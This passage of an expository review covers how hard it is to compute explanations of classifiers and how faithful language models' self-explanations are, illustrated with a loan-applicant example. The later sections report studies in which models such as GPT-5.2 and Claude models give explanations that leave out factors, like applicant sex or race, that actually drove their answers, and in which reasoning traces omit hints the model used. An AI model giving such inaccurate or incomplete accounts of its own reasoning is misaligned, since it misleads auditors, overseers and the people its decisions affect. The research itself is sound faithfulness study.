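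- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

A complexity class is a set of problems of similar difficulty. The definition doesn't mention people, and it assumes that whoever computes the explanation has the model itself, not just black-box access.

### Grades of difficulty

Five complexity classes cover most of the results.

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. If the power is 3, doubling the size means eight times the work.
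- **NP**: a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, although finding the proof may take very long. "Can three changes reverse this decision?" is in NP, because the changed applicant is the proof.
- **coNP**: a "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Do these features form a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because one exception proves that they don't.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**, on the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy: the problem stacks one search on another. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most three features?" can be of this kind. Someone can propose three features, but checking them may itself be a coNP problem.
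- **#P**: the problem is to count solutions, such as the number of ways to fill in an applicant's missing features that lead to approval.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. The comparisons below rely on the standard assumption that no such method exists, and on similar assumptions about the other classes.

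### Local against global

Barceló and colleagues established the results on local explanations for three kinds of model, and Bassan and colleagues added results on global explanations in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. Two of the three kinds are decision diagrams and linear classifiers. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total reaches a threshold.

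| Question | Decision diagram, local | Decision diagram, global | Linear classifier, local | Linear classifier, global | Neural network, local | Neural network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
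| How many completions keep the output? | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The local columns mostly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't settle which of the two is better, because finding the smallest reason is easier for linear models while counting is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues also studied the problem of finding the nearest counterfactual, which is in P for trees and linear models but NP-complete for neural networks.

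Trees make explanations easy to compute because each path to a leaf covers a block of applicants. A program can check a sufficient reason by following every path that fits it and testing whether they all end in the same output. It can count completions by adding up the sizes of the blocks. Neural networks have no such list of blocks, so the obvious fallback is to try every completion. With 30 free features that means 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion completions, which takes 18 minutes at a million per second. With 60 free features it takes about 36,500 years.

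For trees and neural networks, it is surprisingly easier to find the smallest sufficient reason that covers every applicant than the smallest one for a single applicant. Dora's refusal under Model A shows why the local problem is hard. A program could start with all four of her features and drop any that it doesn't need. If it drops her blemished record first, it ends up with her income and job, and never finds that her record alone was enough. To be sure of finding the smallest reason, it may have to check exponentially many sets of features.

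For global reasons, dropping features one at a time works in any order, because a model has only one minimal global reason. For a tree, each step compares pairs of leaves with opposite outputs. In Model B, only the postcode separates the leaf that refuses Ben from the leaf that approves his counterpart outside postcode Z, so the postcode has to stay in the global reason. For a neural network, each step is a coNP-complete problem, but there is only one step per feature. An auditor could use a verifier for each step, which is a program that tries to prove a claim about a network's outputs over a range of inputs.

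### A scorecard that is hard to explain

For linear models, global explanations are harder to compute than local ones. Suppose a scorecard gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four yes-or-no features and approves anyone with at least 5 points.

Local explanations are easy to compute because the program only has to add the largest contributions until they guarantee the result. For example, an applicant with all four features has 10 points. The 4-point feature alone doesn't guarantee approval, but together with the 3-point feature it guarantees 7 points, which is enough, so her smallest sufficient reason has two features.

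A global question is whether the 1-point feature ever changes a decision. It does so only for someone who has exactly 4 points from the other features, which is possible because the 4-point feature alone gives 4. If the pass mark were 9, the person would need exactly 8 points from the other features, and no combination of 4, 3 and 2 gives 8. The 1-point feature would then never change a decision, although its weight would still be 1.

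Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. To check that the other features form a global sufficient reason, a program has to show that no combination of them adds up to the total, which makes this check coNP-complete. The number of combinations grows from 8 with three other features to 1.07 billion with 30.

For both global questions about sufficient reasons, then, a linear model is in the same class as a neural network. Bassan and colleagues conclude that hidden layers (the ones between a network's input and output) make the local versions harder but not the global ones. It would be a mistake to infer that a scorecard is as opaque as a network. The scorecard is only hard to analyse if its weights are very long numbers. Otherwise a program can keep a list of the totals that are possible so far:

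- After the 4-point feature: 0, 4
- After the 3-point feature: 0, 3, 4, 7
- After the 2-point feature: 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9

The last list contains 4 but not 8, which answers the question for both pass marks. If each of 50 features is worth a whole number of points up to 100, the list never has more than 5,001 entries, although the features have over a quadrillion combinations. Barceló and colleagues use a similar method to count completions for linear models with small whole-number weights. For neural networks, counting stays #P-complete even when the weights are small whole numbers.

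The complexity classes also don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since a few layers are enough to make the questions hard. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer theory to show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36, and they showed it only for finding the nearest counterfactual and for networks whose weights don't have too many digits.

### Ensembles

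An ensemble combines several models, usually by a vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining just two linear models can make explanations computationally hard. Checking a local sufficient reason is in P for one linear model but coNP-complete for two, and finding the nearest counterfactual goes from P to NP-complete. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for a neural network.

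Suppose the lender approves only people who pass two scorecards with the same weights, one requiring at least a certain total and the other at most that total. An applicant must then score exactly that total to be approved. Each scorecard is simple, but finding out whether the lender could ever approve anyone is again a subset-sum problem.

Trees combine more gracefully. Every applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, so a program can go through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations. Seventy-five trees with 4 leaves each also have 300 leaves in total, but they have up to 4⁷⁵ combinations, a number with 46 digits. With a small fixed number of trees, checking sufficient reasons, finding nearest counterfactuals, counting completions and computing Shapley values all stay within polynomial time. (Finding the smallest sufficient reason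 doesn't, but that is NP-complete for one tree.)

Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants computable explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are many of them. This advice could easily conflict with what people find readable, since a tree with four leaves is much easier to understand than a tree with a hundred.

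By this measure, ensembles of neural networks are no harder to explain than single networks, because a program can quickly rewrite an ensemble as one larger network.

### Additive models

People can read an additive model one curve at a time. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz found in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) that whether the model's explanations are computable depends on the inputs, the type of curve, and whether the output is a score or a decision.

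| Inputs and curves | Smallest local sufficient reason | Does a feature ever matter? | Shapley values for a score | Shapley values for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of values, any curves | P | coNP-complete | P | #P-complete |
| Continuous values, splines | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Continuous values, neural networks as curves | coNP-hard | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

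When each feature has a short list of possible values, a program can try each feature's values separately. Thirty features with ten values each need only 300 evaluations, even though they allow 10³⁰ possible applicants. Once the program knows how far each feature could lower the total, it can rank the features and keep those that could lower it most, as with the scorecard. If the curves are neural networks with continuous inputs, finding a curve's lowest point can be hard.

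Continuous inputs make it easier to tell whether a feature can ever change a decision. In the scorecard with a pass mark of 9, the last feature never mattered because the other points couldn't add up to 8. With splines and continuous inputs there are no such gaps, so as long as the model approves some people and refuses others, any feature whose contribution varies will change the decision for somebody. An auditor can therefore find out whether postcode matters by checking whether its curve is flat.

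Shapley values are easy to compute for a scorecard's score because each feature's share depends only on that feature. If half of all applicants have each feature on the 4-3-2-1 scorecard, someone with all four gets Shapley values of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to the difference between their 10 points and the average of 5. Once a pass mark turns the score into a decision, the features interact, so each one's share also depends on the others. A provider could answer an applicant's question about the decision with the Shapley values for the score, which can differ from those for the decision.

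Bassan and colleagues suggest making hard cases easier by sorting continuous inputs into bands or rounding the model's weights. Both change the model. If the lender deploys the rounded version, its explanations are exact, but if the lender rounds only to produce explanations, the rounded model is a surrogate, and someone has to check its fidelity to the deployed model.

Neural additive models, whose curves are small neural networks, are in the table's worst row, but a verifier can still do a lot with them. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe a method with two stages:

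1. For each feature separately, use a verifier to narrow down how far that feature could push the total towards the opposite decision, and rank the features.
2. Search the ranking by halves for the point at which fixing the most important features is enough to guarantee the output.

The second stage needs only about 10 verifier queries for 1,000 features. An ordinary network would need about 1,000 queries to find a reason with no unnecessary features, and exponentially many in the worst case to confirm it was the smallest. The guarantee covers a chosen neighbourhood of the applicant, not all possible inputs, but it is still stronger than looking at the curves. People usually draw these from sampled points, and Bassan and colleagues show that a sampled curve can miss a dip deep enough to reverse the decision.

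### Transformers

Transformers are the networks behind most language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that accept or reject a text, and ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. This question is closely related to sufficient reasons. In their example, a set of warning signs is a sufficient reason for a spam filter to reject a message if the filter accepts no message that contains them all.

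It has been proved that, for one idealised kind of transformer with no limit on text length, no program can always answer the question. Limiting the length makes the problem solvable in principle, but it is still NP-hard. Storing numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, also makes it solvable. However, the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, even if P equals NP.

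Checking whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts is even harder. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, under standard assumptions, the time needed grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. An auditor would face this problem when trying to prove that one transformer is a perfect surrogate for another.

The strongest results in both papers allow texts of any length, while a deployed language model reads a limited number of tokens. Even with that limit, there are too many possible texts to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

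### Hard problems with easy cases

A complexity class describes the worst case, and a lender's model may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their proposal. The scorecard with small whole-number weights is one example. Shapley values for neural networks are a better one because someone has measured the difference between the worst case and practice.

The textbook calculation of Shapley values needs the model's expected output for every set of features, and d features form 2ᵈ sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this generally infeasible for more than 20 features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) process the sets in large groups. Their program uses a verifier's methods to calculate the highest and lowest output that the network could give for any set in a group. If the two are equal, the group is finished; otherwise,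 the program splits the group and tries again. At every stage it has guaranteed upper and lower limits on each Shapley value.

They tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 blocks. That gives 2⁶⁴ sets of blocks, more than 10¹⁹, but the program found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for a great many of the sets.

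On tables of data, listing every set was faster than the new program for up to about a million sets, but ran out of memory beyond that. The new program found exact values for up to about 34 million sets. It didn't finish on a dataset with 60 features, but within 13 seconds it had found upper and lower limits that were each within 10% of the network's output from their midpoint. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it never reached useful limits. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to whether the calculation will succeed. The complexity class is too, because the problem is #P-hard in all these cases.

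This makes the proposal less useful for ranking particular models. A lender can't cite a hardness theorem as an excuse for not explaining a neural network, since a verifier might settle the question in seconds. But the theorem means nobody can promise success in advance, so a regulator who needs a guarantee for every model that lenders might submit would have to restrict the kinds of model they use. Otherwise, it is sensible to run the verifier with a time limit and report whatever bounds it has proved.

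### When an approximate answer is enough

An estimate is often enough. Ten thousand random completions are enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of completions that keep the output the same, however many features the model has. But a sufficient reason allows no exceptions, and sampling can't distinguish none from one in a billion.

Barceló and colleagues use a stricter kind of approximation, in which the error must be small relative to the true count, so an estimate can distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. They show that a fast method for computing such estimates exists for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks. This result distinguishes two models that the table puts in the same class.

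Relaxing the explanation has different effects on local and global reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, covers reasons that only have to preserve the output with a certain probability. Model B refuses 11/16 of all applicants but only 3/8 of those with a clean record, so adding Ben's clean record to an empty explanation lowers the probability of preserving his refusal. A program that drops one feature at a time can stop too early, because dropping two features might be acceptable when dropping either one is not.

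Averaging over all applicants removes the problem. Model B gives two random applicants the same output 57% of the time if they have nothing known in common, and 77% of the time if they have the same kind of record. On average, an extra feature never makes the output less predictable, so dropping features one at a time always ends in a reason from which no more features can be removed.

If a fixed dataset is used in place of the whole population, a program can find such a global reason in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. Finding the local version remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles. No fast method can even guarantee a local reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size.

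This is of limited help to an auditor, because the dataset may contain nobody like Ben, and if it does, that person's case may not show up in the average. Exact numbers are also a problem. If no two people in the dataset have exactly the same income, income alone counts as a perfect global reason, because the test compares each person only with others who share that income, and there are none. The auditor would have to group incomes into bands first, and the width of the bands would affect the answer.

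### Computable but unreadable

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with what people already believe about models. They don't claim to have defined interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions depend on human judgement.

A model can be readable without its explanations being computable, and vice versa. The two scorecards that the lender used together could each fit on a page, but perhaps nobody can work out whether any applicant passes both. The tree with 4,096 leaves is too large to read, but a program can quickly find its minimal global sufficient reason, count its approvals or find an applicant's nearest counterfactual.

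Translating a model into a more familiar form doesn't necessarily make it readable. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a program can turn any fixed-precision transformer into an exactly equivalent logical formula, but for some transformers even the shortest such formula is exponentially longer than the transformer. If the target is a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, the growth can be doubly exponential. These translations would be exact global explanations, but too long for anyone to read.

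An auditor can often avoid reading the explanation by asking a narrower question. For example, a program can check whether the 4,096-leaf tree ever uses the postcode to decide an application by looking for two leaves with opposite outputs whose paths conflict only on the postcode. At most about 4.2 million pairs of leaves have opposite outputs, and a computer can check them in seconds. If the program finds a conflicting pair, it can print two applicants who differ only in postcode and receive different decisions, and anyone can confirm the result by running the model on both. If it finds none, it can only report "no", and the auditor has to trust the program or check its work with another one.

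## Whether language models can explain single answers

A program can search a tree's 4,096 leaves for one that depends on the postcode. A language model has no leaves to search, but an auditor can ask it for a reason. Suppose the lender replaces Model B with a language model that makes the same sixteen decisions. It refuses Ben and gives the reason that his income is too low to support the repayments.

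That sentence is a local explanation, but unlike LIME or SHAP, a language model usually writes its explanation without trying any altered inputs, so we can't assume before testing that the text describes f correctly. Words can also express rules that one number per feature can't, such as "A low income leads to refusal unless the applicant has a clean record, a stable job and an address outside postcode Z".

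Fluent text is no evidence of faithfulness, because a model can write equally fluent text about reasons that played no part in its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models to give coherent and helpful answers, and that models tend to agree with their users. Income is the obvious reason for refusing Ben, so a model trained on human writing will probably mention it whether or not it affected the output. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' own decisions.

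### What an explanation implies about other questions

If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this expectation into a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether people can use a model's explanation to predict its outputs on related inputs. A factually wrong explanation, like the one about birds, can pass this test if the model's other answers are consistent with it.

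In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

Let C* be the related inputs for which the explanation implies some output, h(x′) the output a reader infers, and f(x′) the model's actual output. Chen and colleagues define two measures:

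precision = share of inputs x′ in C* for which h(x′) = f(x′)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs in C*

The explanation that Ben's income is too low implies that the lender would refuse the seven other low-income applicants. It refuses six of them, so the precision is 6/7. If we measure similarity as the share of features two applicants have in common, the generality is 3/7. An explanation that cites both his low income and his postcode applies to only three other applicants. The lender refuses all three, so the precision rises to 1, but the generality falls to 1/3.

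On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations. Human ratings of plausibility could not detect them, because the ratings' correlation with precision was only 0.012. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.388.

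Precision has no baseline, however, so a score of 80% might mean only that readers could already guess 80% of the answers.

### Subtracting what an observer could guess

Mayne and colleagues added the baseline in their 2026 study of 18 models. Their test has five steps:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The testers choose a similar case that differs in one or two features.
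3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The first model answers the similar case, and the testers score both predictions.

They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

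If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they closed 30% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets, 1,000 from each. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, the researchers took similar cases from the data instead of inventing them. An earlier method, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones its explanations mention. When Mayne and colleagues used that method to alter one concept at a time, one resulting case described a breast-cancer patient in their thirties who had gone through menopause at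 40 or later.

The table shows averages across five predictors for the models with the lowest and highest gains and for three of the leading models of late 2025.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
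| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

A small model scored best. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, but the proprietary models did not show this trend. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which tested 75 models on different measures, found that larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful. The effect of size seems to depend on the measure.

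Some results were also well below the averages. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

Randomness in Gemma 3 27B's answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. The model can answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can predict it perfectly, but a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91.0%. The predictors reached 34.9% with the model's explanations.

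### Four men and four women

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with most larger models between 6% and 9%. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these cases may be hard questions that the predictors would have gotten wrong without the explanation.

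In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the testers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men, although its stated principle required it to continue again. A preference for sparing women would account for both choices, but the explanation left this out, just as the lender's explanation left out Ben's postcode. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

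Protected characteristics were generally not the main source of misleading explanations. In the income data, changing someone's race, sex or age made highly misleading explanations no more common, while in the breast-cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made them 83% more common. These are averages, so an individual explanation can still omit a protected characteristic that affected the prediction. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, but changed its prediction when those features changed.

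### Whether a model explains itself better than others can

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Across five model families, average NSG ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with self-explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. Self-explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

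In one staff-turnover case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right about a model's answer when they had that model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

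Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of it could come from hidden reasoning before the answer, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce any and still had an advantage. Even so, the result doesn't show that a model observes its own computation, because the same training may lead a model both to give weight to length of service and to write about it.

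The advantage is also small. Outsiders' explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the gain, perhaps because models that give the same answer often use similar criteria. Explanations also reduced the predictors' bias toward expecting a different answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. A generic justification could have some of this effect. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12, so an even stronger predictor might gain less.

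### People as predictors

People, such as applicants, may benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They collected answers and explanations for yes-or-no questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, then produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In some, a language model wrote the follow-up freely, while in others they made a controlled change, such as replacing "all" with "some".

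Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 15 to 16. These gains may overstate how informative the explanations were, because the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On one kind of follow-up question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation. That is below chance for a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the judge often declined to guess.

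With GPT-4's explanations, the 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate encourages them to trust predictions that are still often wrong.

The participants' notes show how an explanation could help or mislead. Participants did well when the follow-up question involved a criterion stated in the explanation. One explanation misled a participant by comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

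The language-model judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so NSG measured with language models is a poor guide to how much people would learn. This measurement still shows that the text contains usable information, which is closer to what an auditor using software needs.

### The smallest change that would matter

Ben could also ask what would have got him the loan. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, for counterfactuals of this kind. They built three small datasets containing every combination of values for two to four features, such as age and education for predicting income. They collected each model's answer for every combination, so they could find the true nearest counterfactual.

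They checked whether each proposed change was valid, meaning that the model gave the other answer when shown the changed case in a new session. They also measured how much larger each change was than necessary. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had used the same kind of validity check.

With no further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that worked but were far too large. o3's proposals were valid 100% of the time. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its proposals were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. This is like telling Ben that he would get the loan with a high income *and* a different address, when either change would be enough.

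When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models made changes that were too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all models and datasets, the share of exact nearest counterfactuals was 2.89% without the instruction and 14.9% with it, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The arithmetic was not the main obstacle, because o3 always identified the closest of four candidates in a separate test. Inconsistency was not the main obstacle either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. Telling the model to do so raised its validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

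These results are compatible with the positive NSG results, because a model may correctly convey that age affects its answer without being able to give the age at which the answer changes. Randl and colleagues tested a simple remedy that works for many purposes. They asked the model for many varied counterfactuals and ran it on each to see which ones worked, which was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. The reliability comes from the check, so an applicant who has only the model's first suggestion doesn't benefit.

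### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something decisive. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether a written explanation is sufficient. Earlier, a sufficient reason was a set of features that fixes the output. For text, the corresponding condition is

P(y | x) = average of P(y | x′) over inputs x′ that could have the same explanation

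where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y for input x.

"Low income" fails this test for Ben if all sixteen applicants are equally common, because the lender refuses only seven of the eight people with low incomes. But if every low-income applicant lived in postcode Z, the lender would refuse them all, and the explanation would be sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation may be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another.

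Free text has no obvious population, so Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply one:

1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. Given only the explanation, it writes other inputs that would fit.
3. It answers those inputs.
4. The testers compare the new answers with the original one.

This favours the model, because it writes the alternatives based on its own beliefs. If a model assumed that all poor applicants live in postcode Z, every poor applicant it made up would live there. It could then pass with the explanation "low income", which would mislead anyone who didn't share the assumption. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger and more accurate models did little better. Where it was also possible to test for specific planted influences, the results of the two tests agreed.

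An NSG of 35% is compatible with this finding, because it leaves 65% of the gap to perfect prediction. (The word "sufficiency" needs care. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) uses it for how well an explanation justifies the *correct* answer, which says nothing about why a model gave a wrong one.)

### Reasoning traces

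Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can be read as a local explanation of the answer. Researchers used to test whether it was one by adding hints to questions. They might ask whether 3! equals 3 or 6, add that someone suggested 3, and see whether a model that adopted the suggestion mentioned it in the trace. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, Anthropic found that DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time. The questions were easy enough for a model to copy the hint without needing the trace, so the result may not apply to problems that require long reasoning.

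Hints also become less useful as models learn to resist them, because a hint that the model ignores has no influence for its explanation to report. NSG avoids this problem, because a change in a patient's symptoms should affect even a very capable model. Mayne and colleagues found that giving predictors the Qwen 3 models' traces improved predictions, but less than giving them the explanations those models wrote for users. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. Earlier comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning over a justification written after the answer.

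### Prediction without the cause

NSG uses successful prediction as a sign of faithfulness, and Ben's case shows how reliable that sign is. Ten applicants differ from Ben in one or two features, and the lender refuses six of them. An observer who knows only that the lender refused Ben, and predicts refusal for all ten, is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the observer reads "his income was too low" and expects approval for everyone with a high income and refusal for everyone else. These predictions are right for eight of the ten, so the NSG is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.50. Although the explanation leaves out the postcode, its score is higher than the average score of any of the 18 models.

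Now suppose the explanation cites Ben's low income and postcode, which together are his smallest sufficient reason. An observer who expects approval whenever either changes is right about only seven applicants, and the NSG falls to 0.25. The better explanation scores worse because the observer infers more from it than it supports. For example, someone with a low income and an unstable job doesn't get a loan by moving house. A more careful observer would make fewer mistakes, but the score would then partly measure the observer's skill.

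An explanation can also predict well by citing something that merely accompanies the cause. Suppose everyone in postcode Z rents, nobody else does, and the model ignores the application form's question about renting. The explanation "he has a low income and rents" would then be false, but it would predict every real applicant's result as well as one that cites the postcode. Similar cases from real data can't show which explanation is true, because renting and the postcode always change together. Testing the model on an artificial applicant who owns a home in postcode Z would, although no such person may exist.

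Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a human decision, writing a rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements for a language model, and that each needs its own evidence. The same applies when the decision is the model's own.

A positive NSG is therefore good evidence that explanations carry information about f, but weak evidence that any one of them identifies the cause. Regardless of the NSG, a single query with Ben's postcode changed would refute the claim that income alone determined the outcome.

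### Masked words and missing commas

A tester could also mask the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes, as in the deletion tests used for conventional classifiers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this is unreliable for language models. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also rely on what it learned in training and still call a review positive after every word of praise has been removed. It may refuse to answer when words are missing, or react to hidden patterns in text written by another language model.

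These are good reasons to distrust the result from a single masked input. Testers can deal with some of them by repeating each run and comparing the effect with that of masking random words. But they can't easily tell whether a model ignored the words its explanation cited, or used them originally and guessed the same answer once they were masked. Herrewijnen and colleagues regard an unchanged answer as possible evidence of unfaithfulness, but in the second case the explanation was correct.

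A strong argument for NSG's approach is that complete, realistic cases avoid the mutilated text. But they don't remove the randomness or the sensitivity to wording, and they are easy to find only when the input is a list of features, as it is for a lender. For questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues had a language model write the cases, and got an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Extending the test from fixed choices to free-form answers is still an open problem.

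### Training models to explain their answers

Nobody has a supply of perfectly faithful explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones by masking each word of a text in turn and measuring its influence:

influence of word w = P(original answer | full text) − P(original answer | text without w)

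Two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were trained to give three styles of explanation based on the most influential word. The model either named the word, blanked it out, or replaced it to reverse the answer. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer in a separate session.

Training on target explanations raised the larger model's pass rate on tweet sentiment from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Training on correct sentiment labels had little effect on the pass rate or lowered it. Training in one style also improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. But some combinations of model, task and style got worse, and most explanations still failed in most settings. The target explanations passed only 30% to 44% of the time on the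 tweet task, partly because changing one word often isn't enough to reverse an answer.

The training and the test both rely on edited words, so they share the weaknesses of masking. The results would be more convincing if the trained models also improved on a different kind of test. Ordinary training may already help. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of the Olmo 3 models' development and found that it rose during the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The largest model reached 34.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training target, but this would reward any text that improves the predictors' guesses, including an explanation of Ben's refusal that never mentions his postcode.

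## Whether language models can describe their general behaviour

An auditor could ask the lender's language model how it decides applications in general, instead of asking about individual refusals. Suppose it answers that it approves anyone who has a clean record and either a high income or a stable job. This is Model A's rule, and it gives the right output for every applicant except Ben.

The answer is a global explanation, but unlike a surrogate or an effect plot, it comes from a question and not from measurements of f. Testing it takes four steps:

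1. Ask the model for its rule or tendency in one conversation.
2. Give it cases to decide in other conversations, and record the outputs.
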